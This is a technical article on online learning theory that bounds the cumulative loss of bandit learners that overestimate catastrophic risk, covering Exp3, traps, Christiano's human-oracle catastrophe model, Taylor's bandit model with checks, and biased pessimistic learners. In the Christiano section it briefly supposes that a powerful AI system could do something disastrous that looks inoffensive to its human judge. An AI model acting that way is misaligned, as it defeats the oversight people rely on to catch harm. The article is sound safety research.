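# Bounding the cumulative loss of learning agents that overestimate catastrophic risk

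## Why rare catastrophes break ordinary regret guarantees

Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies agents that make repeated decisions and learn from the results. Theorists usually judge such an agent by its regret, which is roughly the gap between its reward and the reward the best fixed choice would have earned. The field's central theorems bound this gap, but the bounds are useful only if no single mistake causes a very large loss. Where a mistake can be catastrophic, a designer may want the agent to act on risk estimates that are deliberately too high. Each overestimate then causes some loss, perhaps through a needless inspection or the refusal of a harmless action. A small literature, drawing on bandit algorithms and Bayesian statistics, studies how large the sum of these losses can grow.

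Suppose a controller at a chemical plant picks one of two settings every morning. The slow setting earns 0.5 units of profit a day and never harms anyone. The fast setting earns 0.9 units a day, but each day it has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an explosion that destroys the plant. The controller knows none of these numbers at the start. If it runs the fast setting for a thousand days, the chance that it sees an explosion is about one in ten thousand, so its records will almost certainly show only that the fast setting earns more. A learner that relies on those records will settle on the fast setting. But if an explosion is as bad as losing a billion units of profit, the fast setting causes 100 units of expected damage a day while earning only 0.4 units more than the slow one.

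### Regret and the Exp3 algorithm

Learning theorists call this a bandit problem and each option an arm. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K arms and collects its reward, a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the rewards of the other arms. Regret is the total reward of the best fixed arm minus the learner's total reward. A good learner has sublinear regret, which means its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

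In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and every pull is a fresh draw from it. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent can set the rewards however it likes, even with full knowledge of the learner's method. A learner can still achieve something against such an opponent, but only if it randomises. Otherwise the opponent can predict the next arm and give it a reward of 0 and every other arm a reward of 1, so the learner earns nothing. An exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* is to show that the learner's regret over T rounds with K arms is then at least T(1 − 1/K).

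Exp3, the standard algorithm for the adversarial case, picks its arms at random. It keeps a weight for each arm, all equal at the start. In every round it draws an arm with a probability that depends mostly on the weights, with a small share γ of the probability spread evenly over all K arms. It then estimates the drawn arm's reward as the reward it received divided by the probability of drawing that arm, and every other arm's reward as zero. These estimates are right on average, because an arm with probability p is drawn a fraction p of the time and its reward is then multiplied by 1/p. Finally, Exp3 multiplies the drawn arm's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimate.

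If payoffs lie between a and b, and γ suits the number of rounds, then Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

(b − a) · 2√(e − 1) · √(T K ln K).

With two arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, this comes to about 3,090 units, or 0.003 units per round. There is little room for improvement, because Auer and colleagues also show that for every algorithm, there is some assignment of rewards between 0 and 1 on which its expected regret is at least a twentieth of √(KT) or of T, whichever is smaller.

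### Putting a price on catastrophe

None of this mentions explosions. The obvious way to bring them in is to subtract them from the reward. Let R be the reward of an arm in some round and C the probability that pulling it in that round causes a catastrophe. The net payoff is

M = R − C/τ,

where τ, the risk tolerance, is the catastrophe probability that cancels one unit of reward. At the plant τ is 10⁻⁹, since a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion units is worth one unit. For a disaster on a larger scale than a lost plant, a designer might want τ to be something like 10⁻²⁰.

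With τ that small, a bound on regret also keeps the chance of catastrophe low. Suppose that one arm is always safe and that the learner's regret, measured in net payoff, is at most B. The safe arm's net total is at least zero, so the learner's is at least −B. The learner's rewards add up to at most T, so its risks, summed over all rounds, add up to at most τ(B + T). The chance of ever causing a catastrophe is no greater than that sum. If B and T are both a million and τ is 10⁻²⁰, that chance is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Low regret in net payoff would therefore give a cautious designer the guarantee they want.

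But B depends on τ. Net payoffs run from −1/τ to 1, so the factor (b − a) in the Exp3 bound is now about 10²⁰, and the bound for the million-round example rises from 3,090 to 3,090 × 10²⁰ units. One certain catastrophe costs 10²⁰ units, so the theorem allows about three thousand certain catastrophes in a million rounds. Multiplying B by τ to get a ceiling on the probability of disaster gives about 3,090, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is still sublinear, but it guarantees regret per round below one unit only after about 10⁴¹ rounds.

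A better algorithm won't solve this problem as long as net payoffs can fall anywhere in that range, because the lower bound on regret also grows with the range. For the same million rounds, the lower bound equals the loss from about seventy certain catastrophes.

Exp3 works on payoffs between 0 and 1, so a user with a wider range has to rescale it. If the range runs from −10²⁰ to 1, two harmless arms that earned 0.5 and 0.9 differ by only 4 × 10⁻²¹ after rescaling, which is too little for the learner to tell them apart in any realistic number of rounds. Meanwhile, it keeps sampling the dangerous arm, because it spreads a share γ of its probability evenly across all arms. With two arms and a million rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.0009, so each arm gets at least about 450 pulls on average, however badly it has performed. On an ordinary bad arm, those pulls lose little and let the learner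 check whether the arm has changed, but on an arm that can blow up the plant, any one of them could cause the catastrophe.

Two simple repairs fail. The first is to leave C out of the payoff and apply Exp3 to R alone. This restores the small bound, but on the wrong quantity, and at the plant the algorithm would favour the fast setting. The second is to bound regret with high probability instead of only in expectation. This addresses a real weakness, since Lattimore and Szepesvári describe problems on which, in long enough runs, Exp3 has a more than 1 in 131 chance of a regret of at least a quarter of the number of rounds. Some variants of the algorithm, including one by Auer and colleagues, keep regret low with high probability. But their bounds also scale with the payoff range, so the factor of 10²⁰ remains.

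### Traps

So far we have treated a catastrophe as a very large loss after which the learner continues. Real catastrophes often make continuing impossible. A trap is a state from which the lost value can never be recovered, and a learner that may fall into one faces a difficulty unrelated to the size of the payoffs.

Regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds T even when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, as in this example adapted from a note in Lattimore and Szepesvári. There are two possible worlds. In the first, every round pays 1 if the learner's first choice was the left arm and 0 if it was the right. In the second, the roles are reversed. The learner has no evidence about which world it is in before its first choice, and later evidence is of no use because that choice has already fixed every payoff. If the learner goes left with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T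 in the first world and pT in the second, and at least one of these is T/2 or more.

This is consistent with the Exp3 theorem, which holds against any opponent, because of how regret is ordinarily defined. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm on the rewards that were on offer in the rounds as they actually unfolded. After a wrong first choice, both arms give zero reward forever, so the best fixed arm does no better than the learner from then on. Ordinary regret is therefore at most 1, even though the learner has lost all later reward. To measure that loss, we have to compare the learner's total reward with what it would have received had it chosen differently from the start, and no learner has a general guarantee for that comparison.

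Reinforcement learning has to address this problem explicitly because in its standard model, the Markov decision process, the learner's action in each state affects both the reward and the next state. Since the learner can only find out that an action leads to a trap by trying it, Lattimore and Szepesvári call competing with a fully informed agent "hopeless" in such cases, and they restrict themselves to processes in which every state is reachable from every other. The regret bound they then prove grows in proportion to the diameter of the process, which is the expected time the quickest route takes between the two states furthest apart. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. They also mention that regret can still be defined where traps exist by restarting the measurement when the learner gets caught. This makes sense mathematically, but it leaves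 out the loss from entering the trap, the only mistake that mattered.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the same assumption runs through the field more generally. Most algorithms with regret guarantees in effect try every behaviour and keep what works. The theorems about them assume that actions have no lasting effects, that the effects are reversible, or that somebody resets the learner at the start of each episode. Sublinear regret bounds depend on this assumption even where nobody states it, because they allow any number of serious mistakes as long as the average regret goes to zero. Suppose a learner runs a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds. The average risk tends to zero as T grows, but with 10,000 rounds the risk is 1 per cent per round, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and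 colleagues therefore multiply the per-round chances of avoiding catastrophe instead of adding up payoffs, and require the learner's total shortfall relative to a trusted mentor to go to zero.

They also conclude, it seems correctly, that no algorithm can make an agent safe if the agent can learn only by trying things. An untried action might be wonderful or fatal, and the agent cannot tell which from its own experience, so it needs information from another source.

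### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a general model of how an agent could learn to avoid catastrophes. The agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training the agent can consult an oracle, in the simplest case a human reviewer, who labels transcripts as catastrophic or not. The reviewer can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. Once an episode is under way, the agent has no time to consult anyone, and if a real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent has failed permanently.

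Christiano scores a learning method separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward assuming no catastrophe occurs, so he doesn't have to choose an exchange rate such as τ. But when one method is safer and another earns more, these two scores don't determine which is better. Comparing the methods' net payoffs does, but it requires choosing a value of τ.

The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does, and the agent's target is to do as well as the best of these. This assumption fails if the oracle judges by outcomes alone and the environment can do anything computable, because for any outcome the oracle would condemn, some environment brings it about no matter how the agent behaves. Either the environment must be limited or the oracle must judge the agent's decisions. Christiano leans towards judging decisions,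 and would count a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to observations it could reasonably be expected to handle. The oracle must still be able to recognise a bad decision, and he grants that a powerful system might do something disastrous that looks inoffensive to a human judge.

With unlimited access to the oracle, a training procedure could in principle run the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever it found a catastrophic transcript, it would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. For a competent learner this process eventually ends, and catastrophes occur only in these hypothetical runs. The obstacle is that the search is exponentially large.

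### Checks and deployment rounds

The bandit version of the idea drops the search and lets the learner gather information one round at a time. The learner picks an arm and then tosses a biased coin, whose bias it may set according to the arm. On heads, the round is a check. The learner observes the arm's reward and catastrophe risk but does not carry out the action, so it earns nothing and harms nobody. On tails, the learner deploys the action and the net payoff counts, but the learner doesn't observe it. At the plant, a check would be a morning when engineers simulate the proposed run while the machinery stands idle.

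An exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári has nearly the same structure. Apples arrive at a packing plant, a few of them rotten, and the only way to test an apple is to bite it, after which it can't be sold and earns nothing. Selling a good apple earns one unit, and selling a rotten one loses c. If an apple is rotten with probability p, selling it untested earns 1 − p − pc on average, so on that day's earnings alone, selling is better than biting only when p is below 1/(1 + c). When c is 10²⁰, this threshold is about 10⁻²⁰, and a packer who can't establish that p is below it will bite many good apples.

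Checks count against the learner, because the comparison is with the best arm deployed in every single round. Write b for the probability of a check in a given round, i for the arm the learner picked and i* for the best fixed arm. The expected regret is the sum over all rounds of

M(i*) − (1 − b) · M(i).

A learner that always checks has b = 1 throughout. It never causes a catastrophe, but it also earns no reward, so its regret equals the total reward the best arm would have earned. If the learner never checks, b = 0 and it finds out nothing about the risks it takes.

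Any useful policy lies between these extremes, and how often the learner should check depends on the risk, which it can only estimate. Because an underestimate can be fatal, it seems sensible to require overestimates. If a learner with perfect knowledge of the risks would check one round in a thousand, it would give up about 1,000 rounds in a million. A learner with inflated estimates that checks one round in ten gives up about 100,000, and one that treats every round as dangerous gives up all of them. So any guarantee will need a limit on the inflation (an overestimation factor) and some assurance that the agent's beliefs, on which the estimates rest, contain a grain of truth. How much does the agent lose in total if it always errs on the side of caution?

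## How far risk estimates may exceed the true risk

To put a figure on the cost of caution, we need to know how often a learner would check if it knew the true risks. For an arm with catastrophe risk C, the ideal checking probability is

a = min(C/(zτ), 1).

Here C/τ is the expected damage from deploying the arm once, in units of reward, and the designer chooses the cap z, which must be at least 1. If the expected damage is z or more, the learner checks every time it picks the arm and so never deploys it. Below the cap, the checking rate is proportional to the expected damage, so an arm with no risk needs no checks.

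At the chemical plant, a day on the fast setting causes 100 units of expected damage. With a cap of 500, the controller should check on a fifth of the days when it picks that setting. With a cap of 100 or less, it should check on all of them. The slow setting never harms anyone, so its ideal checking rate is zero whatever the cap.

The cap limits the damage that the learner can expect in any one round. An arm with an ideal rate a below 1 has an expected damage of za, and the learner deploys it with probability 1 − a, so the expected damage in that round is za(1 − a), which is never more than z/4. For the fast setting, this comes to 80 units a day. That is still far more than the 0.9 that the setting earns, and a controller that knew the risk would not pick it at all. The rate is ideal only for deciding how often to check an arm that the learner has already picked using Exp3.

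### A limit on the total

A real learner doesn't know C and has to work with an estimate â of the ideal rate. The bandit model puts two conditions on these estimates. In every round, â must be at least as large as a. Over the whole run, the estimates may add up to at most H times the ideal rates:

Σ âₜ ≤ H · Σ aₜ.

Both sums run over the arms that the learner picked, so a very inaccurate estimate for an arm it never picks does not affect them. The overestimation factor, H, is a constant of at least 1. The expected number of checks is the sum of the checking probabilities, so if the learner checks at its estimated rates, overestimating the risk multiplies the expected number of checks by at most H.

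H applies to the total, so in a single round the estimate can be ten or a thousand times too high. Suppose that over 10,000 days the controller picks the fast setting 100 times and the slow setting 9,900 times. With a cap of 500, the ideal rates add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20. The table gives the smallest H that would cover each of several errors.

| Estimated rates | Sum over 10,000 days | Smallest H |
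|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 20 | 1 |
| Twenty slow days at rate 1, all other days right | 40 | 2 |
| Every rate tripled | 60 | 3 |
| All fast days at rate 1, slow days right | 100 | 5 |
| Slow days at rate 0.01, fast days right | 119 | about 6 |
| Every day at rate 1 | 10,000 | 500 |

The twenty false alarms are gross errors, since on those days the controller treats a setting with no risk as one it must never run. They add only 20 checks, though, and an H of 2 covers them. The floor of 0.01 is a much smaller error on any one day, but it applies on 9,900 days and adds 99 checks.

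The floor can also require a larger H as time passes. If the controller picks only the slow setting after day 10,000, the ideal sum stays at 20 while the sum of the estimates keeps growing. By day 100,000 the estimates total 1,019 and H has to be about 51, and by day one million H has to be about 501. But if fast days continue at the old frequency, 100 in every 10,000, both sums grow together and an H of 6 is always enough. The same estimation method can therefore satisfy the condition in one environment and violate it in another, and a designer can't tell which by examining the method alone.

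The condition gets harder to meet as the learner gets better at picking safe arms. Once it settles on a harmless arm, the ideal sum stops growing, and the estimates for that arm have to shrink fast enough that their total stays bounded. If the estimates fall as 1/t², where t is the round number, their total never exceeds about 1.65. If they fall as 1/t, the total reaches about 10 after 10,000 rounds and 14 after a million, and it eventually passes any limit.

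Still, a limit on the total is much easier to meet than a limit on every case. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a simpler bandit model in which the learner guesses where catastrophes are likely to lie. The guess must contain a grain of truth for every arm on every input, which rules out severe underestimates, but such a guess may be very difficult to find, according to the post's discussion. The model with checks is just as strict about underestimates, which it forbids in every round, but it lets the learner average out its overestimates.

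### When there is no risk to overestimate

If the learner picks only harmless arms, the ideal rates add up to zero, so a single estimate of 0.001 in 10,000 rounds violates the condition for every finite H. This case matters because the bandit model assumes that at least one arm never carries any risk. A learner that always picked such an arm would cause no harm, yet it would violate the condition unless it was certain that the arm was safe.

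An additive allowance A repairs this:

Σ âₜ ≤ H · Σ aₜ + A.

With A = 100, the controller can check the slow setting at a rate of 0.01 for 10,000 days even if it never picks anything else. The allowance adds at most A expected checks, and each check loses at most one unit of reward, so the additional loss is at most A.

A fixed allowance A eventually runs out if the rate of checks has a constant floor, since a rate of 0.01 adds up to 10,000 checks in a million rounds. But A can grow with the number of rounds, T. If the rate falls as 1/√t, the checks add up to about 200 in 10,000 rounds and about 2,000 in a million, so A grows with √T and the loss per round still tends to zero.

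### Why underestimates get no allowance

The model averages overestimates but forbids underestimates outright because a single underestimate can lose far more than checking in every round. Take an arm that is certain to cause a catastrophe, so that C = 1, and let τ be 10⁻²⁰. With any realistic cap, the ideal checking rate is 1. If the learner estimates this rate as 0.5, it deploys the arm with probability 0.5, and its expected loss in that round is 5 × 10¹⁹ units. A learner that checked in every one of a million rounds would lose at most a million units, so the expected loss from the single underestimate is at least fifty trillion times as large. Even at a checking rate of 0.999999, the expected loss in that round is 10¹⁴ units.

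More generally, if the learner raises its checking rate by d in some round, it loses d(R − C/τ) in expected net payoff, which is at most d because R is at most 1. If it lowers the rate by d, it loses d(C/τ − R), which can be as large as d/τ.

If the expected damage of an arm exceeds its reward, the first of these losses is negative, so the learner gains by checking too often. At the plant, tripling the rate for the fast setting from 0.2 to 0.6 gives up 0.36 units of profit but saves 40 units of expected damage on each day that the controller picks it. H includes these checks along with the useless ones, so it can overstate the loss from caution, which comes only from checks on arms that were worth deploying.

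The size of the difference also explains why a learner can't make up for low estimates on some days with high estimates on others. Ten thousand needless checks of a harmless arm don't reduce the damage from deploying a deadly one once.

### Caution without feedback

So far the estimates have only affected how often the learner checks an arm that it has already picked. Many learners use their estimates to choose the arm and learn only from the arms they choose, so they may never correct an overestimate of risk.

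Suppose the plant gets a new setting that is harmless and earns 0.9 units a day, but the controller overestimates its risk and puts its net payoff at 0.3. The slow setting earns 0.5, so the controller keeps using it and loses 0.4 units a day. Its regret grows linearly with time, reaching 4,000 units after 10,000 days. The controller never corrects its estimate because it only collects data on the slow setting. If it had instead overvalued an ordinary setting, estimating 0.9 when the true payoff was 0.3, it would have run that setting and soon discovered the error.

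Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses this asymmetry, known as the Hot Stove Effect. Learners that pursue options they think are good and avoid options they think are bad will correct overestimates of value but not underestimates. Overestimating an option's risk means underestimating its value. Denrell proves that the bias remains even when learners use a doubtful option less instead of dropping it. He also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate the value of an option.

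A learner can underestimate an option's value because it stops trying the option after a bad result. Suppose an option pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and a learner tries it a second time only if the first payoff was 1. Half the time, the learner stops with an estimate of 0. In the other half, its final average is 0.5 or 1, with equal chance. The mean of these estimates is 0.375, although the true value is 0.5. The draws are fair, so the bias comes entirely from the decision to stop. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a general theorem about procedures that favour options with better records. Under an additional condition on how the procedure treats the other options, the average of the data it collects on any option is, in expectation, no higher than the option's true mean. High early averages tend to fall back towards the true mean as more data arrive, but low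 ones often go uncorrected because the procedure samples those options less.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when a greedy learner, which fits a model to its data and always takes the arm that looks best, gets permanently stuck. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate models, one of them true, and the answer depends on whether the list contains a decoy. A decoy is a false model under which an inferior arm looks best and which correctly predicts that arm's reward. The controller's mistaken model of the new setting is a decoy because it makes the slow setting look best and correctly predicts that the slow setting will yield 0.5 units a day, so running the slow setting can't expose the mistake.

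If the list contains no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time. If it contains one, and the learner starts with a single sample of each arm, then with some positive probability it takes the decoy's arm in every later round, so its expected regret grows linearly. The probability may be very small, but it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Knowing how the arms are related can remove the decoys. If the controller knew that the payoffs of the slow and new settings add up to 1.4, it could infer from a payoff of 0.5 on the slow setting that the new one's payoff is 0.9. Catastrophic risks are seldom related by such a simple rule, and a record of uneventful days on one setting usually doesn't show how dangerous another one is.

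### Pessimists on a review site

Slivkins and colleagues' greedy learner has no particular bias. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for agents that are pessimistic by design. In its model, T customers arrive at a review site one after another. Each reads all the earlier reviews, buys one of two products and leaves a review of 1 or 0. A product's quality is its probability of earning a 1, and the better product's quality is higher by Δ. The site starts with N₀ reviews of each product.

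Each customer buys the product they score higher. A neutral customer scores a product by its average review. A pessimist subtracts √(η/n) from that average, where n is the number of reviews and η measures the degree of pessimism. An optimist adds the same amount. The pessimist's subtraction is much like an inflated risk estimate, because it gives a product with few reviews a score close to the worst value the evidence allows.

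Now suppose that all the customers are pessimists. The theorem requires that neither quality is close to 0 or 1, that N₀ exceeds a certain multiple of η, and, for its simplest form, that the gap is at most of order 1/√N₀. Then with a probability of at least order 1/√N₀, no customer ever buys the better product. Each purchase of the worse product loses Δ, so the expected regret is at least of order

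(Δ/√N₀) · T,

which is linear in the number of customers. For larger gaps, the bound on the probability has a further factor that shrinks exponentially with N₀Δ², because the initial reviews then usually reveal which product is better.

Suppose two products have qualities of 0.51 and 0.50, each has 1,600 initial reviews, and η = 1. By bad luck, the better product starts with an average of 0.49, while the worse one starts at 0.50. A pessimist subtracts 0.025 from both averages, getting scores of 0.465 and 0.475, and buys the worse product, as does everyone after that. By the time the worse product has 160,000 reviews, the subtraction has shrunk to 0.0025, so if its average is still 0.50, its score has risen to 0.4975. The better product's score is still 0.465 because nobody has bought it since.

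The proof likewise relies on two pieces of bad luck: the better product's initial average is somewhat too low, and the worse product's running average never falls much below its true quality. The chance error in an average of N₀ reviews is about 1/√N₀, which is at least comparable to the gap, so the probability of the first doesn't vanish as N₀ grows. The second has a probability of order 1/√N₀. The two are independent because they involve reviews of different products, so the probability of both is also of order 1/√N₀. Pessimism then entrenches the mistake. The conference version, *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior*, explains that each purchase raises the lower bound for the product that customers already prefer, which strengthens their preference.

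When the gap is small enough for the simple form of the theorem, a hundred times as many initial reviews reduce the lower bound on the probability of failure only by a factor of ten. The degree of pessimism, which may differ between customers, affects only how large N₀ must be for the bound to hold. Once N₀ is large enough, the same bound applies to a population of mild pessimists and a population of extreme ones.

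The theorem doesn't prove that pessimists do worse than neutral customers, because the failure probability guaranteed for each is of the same order. But in simulations by Banihashem and colleagues, failures were common and became more frequent as customers went from optimistic to neutral to pessimistic. The simulations had two arms, with success rates of either 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.51 and 0.49. They ran each case 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

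Correct initial beliefs don't by themselves prevent the failure either. Banihashem and colleagues also consider Bayesian customers who have no initial reviews and whose prior matches the distribution from which the qualities are drawn. Each customer buys the product with the higher expected quality. If the prior puts the expected qualities at 0.6 and 0.4, then with a probability of at least 0.2 nobody ever tries the second product. Under Bayesian updating, the expected difference in quality changes with the evidence, but its average over all possible histories stays at 0.2. When somebody first tries the second product, the expected difference must have fallen to zero or below. The histories in which nobody tries it must therefore contribute at least 0.2 to the average, and since the difference can't exceed 1, they must have a probability of at least 0.2. The second product may be the better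 one in some of these histories, and for a broad class of priors this happens often enough to make expected regret linear.

Optimists avoid this failure because acting on their errors produces data. An optimist adds a large bonus to its estimate of a product with few reviews, buys the product and leaves a review, which shrinks the bonus. For a fixed gap, Banihashem and colleagues bound the regret of optimists by order T · e^(−cη) + η, where c is a positive constant. If η is fixed, the first term still grows linearly in T, so moderate optimism only makes failure rarer. If η grows in proportion to log T, the regret is of order log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

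Only some customers need to be optimists. If each customer is an optimist with probability q, the second term in the bound becomes η/q, and the others can be as pessimistic as the model allows. The optimists buy the better product often enough to establish its quality, and the pessimists then read the reviews and switch.

### What checks change

A user of the review site loses at most one unit by trying a product, so a few optimists can correct self-confirming pessimism with little loss. At the plant, an optimist would discover that a setting is dangerous by running it. Designers therefore cannot rely on optimists where they have the strongest reason to make an agent pessimistic, and the missing information has to come from a mentor or from checks.

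A check changes the effect of an overestimate. On the review site, a low score keeps customers away from a product and stops the flow of reviews. In the model with checks, a high risk estimate makes the learner check an arm more often but does not directly affect which arm it picks. The learner therefore gets the most information about the arms it rates riskiest, provided it picks them, and Exp3 keeps picking every arm from time to time.

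Suppose a learner keeps picking a harmless arm that it suspects is dangerous. It starts by checking the arm every time and lowers its checking rate to 1/(n + 1) after n checks that find no harm. The average wait for the next check is then n + 1 rounds, so the learner makes about √(2T) checks in T rounds, or roughly 140 in 10,000 rounds and 1,400 in a million. Its loss per round tends to zero, even though it starts with the highest possible risk estimate. By contrast, the pessimistic customers lose Δ in every round once they are stuck.

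This rule works only if clean checks are evidence about later rounds, as they are at a plant where each setting has a fixed risk. But if an adversary sets the risks, it can keep an arm harmless until the checking rate has fallen and then make it deadly. No record of clean checks can rule that out, so any guarantee against an adversary has to assume that the estimates are high enough in every round, rather than derive this from the data.

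## The regret bound for a learner that checks before acting

The main theorem about the bandit model with checks assumes suitable overestimates and bounds the loss from acting on them. Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of checks grow no faster than T^(5/6). Neither bound contains the risk tolerance τ, so the factor of 10²⁰ that made the ordinary Exp3 bound useless disappears. The proof is short, but the original version has some gaps, all repairable, and one loose estimate that makes the bound much weaker than necessary.

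### The order of moves

The model comes from an idea of Jessica Taylor's. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner fixes a probability of picking each of the K arms and, for each arm, the probability b with which it will check if it picks that arm.
2. The adversary, knowing how likely the learner is to pick each arm, sets the reward R and the catastrophe risk C of every arm.
3. The learner draws an arm at random.
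4. The learner tosses a coin with that arm's bias b, and either checks the arm and observes R and C, or deploys it and observes nothing.

The adversary can react to everything the learner has done so far, but it has to move before the random draws. Its choice of risks is also limited. The learner fixes its estimate â before the adversary fixes C, yet â must be at least as high as the ideal checking probability a = min(C/(zτ), 1). An adversary free to choose any risk could break this condition by making some arm with â below 1 certain to cause a catastrophe. The condition therefore restricts the adversary as well as the learner, because the adversary may choose the rewards freely but must keep the risks within the learner's estimates. How a learner could obtain estimates this reliable is a separate problem, to which Bayesian priors are one answer.

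The model also assumes that at least one arm carries no risk in any round, though the learner need not know which. For many systems, doing nothing is such an arm. The controller of a chemical plant, for example, can leave the machinery idle. But a self-driving car on a motorway does not have this option, because stopping suddenly is also dangerous. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ensure that their agent has a safe option by always letting it abstain for a payoff of 0.

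### A payoff with a floor

The learner does not try to maximise the net payoff directly, because that can fall to −1/τ. It uses a substitute payoff that stops counting damage at the cap z:

S = R − min(C/τ, z) = R − za.

S equals the net payoff when the expected damage is at most z, and it never falls below −z. For a run of a million rounds, z is 10 in the theorem. The plant's slow setting then has a substitute payoff of 0.5, the same as its net payoff. The fast setting, with 100 units of expected damage a day, has a substitute payoff of −9.1 instead of −99.1. This is still far below the slow setting's payoff, and the payoffs now span 11 units instead of a billion.

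The learner checks at the rate

b = max(â, γ),

where γ is a base rate, a different quantity from the share of probability that Exp3 spreads evenly over the arms. The learner needs a base rate in order to learn about rewards. If it knows that two arms are harmless, its estimates for both can be zero, and without a base rate it would never find out which of them earns more.

Since the learner observes payoffs only during checks, it has to give Exp3 an estimate, Ŝ, which is S/b if the learner checked and zero if it deployed. In a million-round run the base rate b is 0.1, so an arm that is known to be harmless and earns 0.5 gets an estimate of 5 in a tenth of the rounds in which the learner picks it and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. Exp3 already makes the same kind of correction for arms it seldom draws, and the learner adds a second one for checks. To separate the two in the proof,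 we can imagine the learner tossing a coin for every arm, before it draws one, to decide whether it would check that arm. Every arm then has a value of Ŝ in every round, and Exp3 receives the value for the arm it draws.

### From the substitute to the true payoff

The learner's regret is Σ [M(i*) − (1 − b) · M(i)], and we want to replace the net payoff M by S.

For the best arm this is easy. The cap can only reduce the deduction for damage, so S is never lower than M, and using S(i*) can only increase the total. For the arm that the learner picked, (1 − b) · M(i) and (1 − b) · S(i) are always equal. If the expected damage is at most z, then M and S are the same. If it is more than z, the ideal rate is 1, so the overestimate is also 1, the learner is certain to check, and both products are zero. Therefore

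regret ≤ Σ [S(i*) − S(i)] + Σ b · S(i).

The first sum is the substitute regret. The second is at most Σ b, the expected number of checks, because S never exceeds 1.

The probability of a catastrophe is also bounded. At the ideal checking rate, the expected damage in a round is at most z/4, and checking more often can only reduce it. The probability of a catastrophe is τ times the expected damage, so over T rounds it is at most zτT/4. With τ = 10⁻²⁰, a cap of z = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

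This ceiling depends only on the overestimates, so it holds even if the learner picks its arms in the worst possible way. Anything that goes wrong in the rest of the proof can increase the regret but not the ceiling.

### Learning from noisy estimates

The estimates Ŝ are right on average, because the learner checks with probability b and then divides by b. They can be large, though. S lies between −z and 1 and b is at least γ, so the original proof takes the estimates to lie between −z/γ and 1/γ. Exp3's standard bound is proportional to this range, and the regret measured in Ŝ is at most

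L = 2√(e − 1) · ((z + 1)/γ) · √(T K ln K).

Regret measured in Ŝ is not yet regret measured in S, since the estimates contain errors. Given everything that happened before, each error is zero on average and at most z/γ in size. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about sums of such errors, implies that their total exceeds

N = (z/γ) · √(2T ln(3/δ))

with probability at most δ/3. The proof applies the inequality once to the errors for the arms that the learner picked and once to the errors for the best arm. With high probability, then, the substitute regret is at most

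B = L + 2N.

Azuma's inequality also applies to the coin tosses that decide whether the learner checks. With probability at least 1 − δ/3, the number of checks exceeds the sum of the checking probabilities by at most 2√(2T ln(3/δ)). For a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,700 checks.

### Counting the checks

Low substitute regret is connected to few checks because an arm that needs frequent checks has a low substitute payoff. The connection isn't obvious, since the substitute regret doesn't count checks.

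The riskless arm never has a negative payoff. The best arm does at least as well in total, and S is never lower than M, so the best arm's substitute payoffs add up to at least zero. The learner's substitute payoffs therefore add up to at least −B. But this total is also the sum of the rewards, which is at most T, minus z times the sum of the ideal rates. Rearranging gives

Σ a ≤ (T + B)/z.

The overestimates add up to at most H times as much, where H is the overestimation factor, and the base rate adds at most γT:

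Σ b ≤ H(T + B)/z + γT.

Adding the substitute regret gives the full bound:

regret ≤ B + H(T + B)/z + γT.

If the estimates satisfy only the weaker condition with an additive allowance A, then A is added to both bounds.

The derivation uses the riskless arm only to show that the best arm's total is not negative, so we can weaken the assumption. If the best arm causes d units of expected damage per round on average, its total is at least −dT, and the sum of the ideal rates is at most ((1 + d)T + B)/z. A small unavoidable risk increases the number of checks slightly. But if the plant had only the fast setting, d would be 100, and the bound would be useless unless the cap were well above 100.

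### Choosing the cap and the base rate

A higher cap makes each risky pick look worse, so a learner with low substitute regret can't pick risky arms often and needs fewer checks. However, a higher cap also widens the range of the estimates and slows learning. A higher base rate makes the estimates less noisy but requires more checks on harmless arms.

The theorem sets γ = T^(−1/6) and z = T^(1/6). Then z/γ is T^(1/3), and both L and N are of order T^(1/3) · √T = T^(5/6). T/z and γT are also T^(5/6). Both the regret and the number of checks therefore grow as T^(5/6), multiplied by factors that depend on K, δ and H. The table gives the bounds as shares of the number of rounds, for two arms and δ = 0.05.

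| | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, z | 10 | 100 |
| Base rate, γ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Substitute regret, B | 91% | 8.8% |
| Checks due to estimated risk | 19% × H | 1.1% × H |
| Checks due to the base rate | 10% | 1% |
| Bound on regret if H = 1 | 120% | 11% |
| Bound on regret if H = 10 | 292% | 21% |

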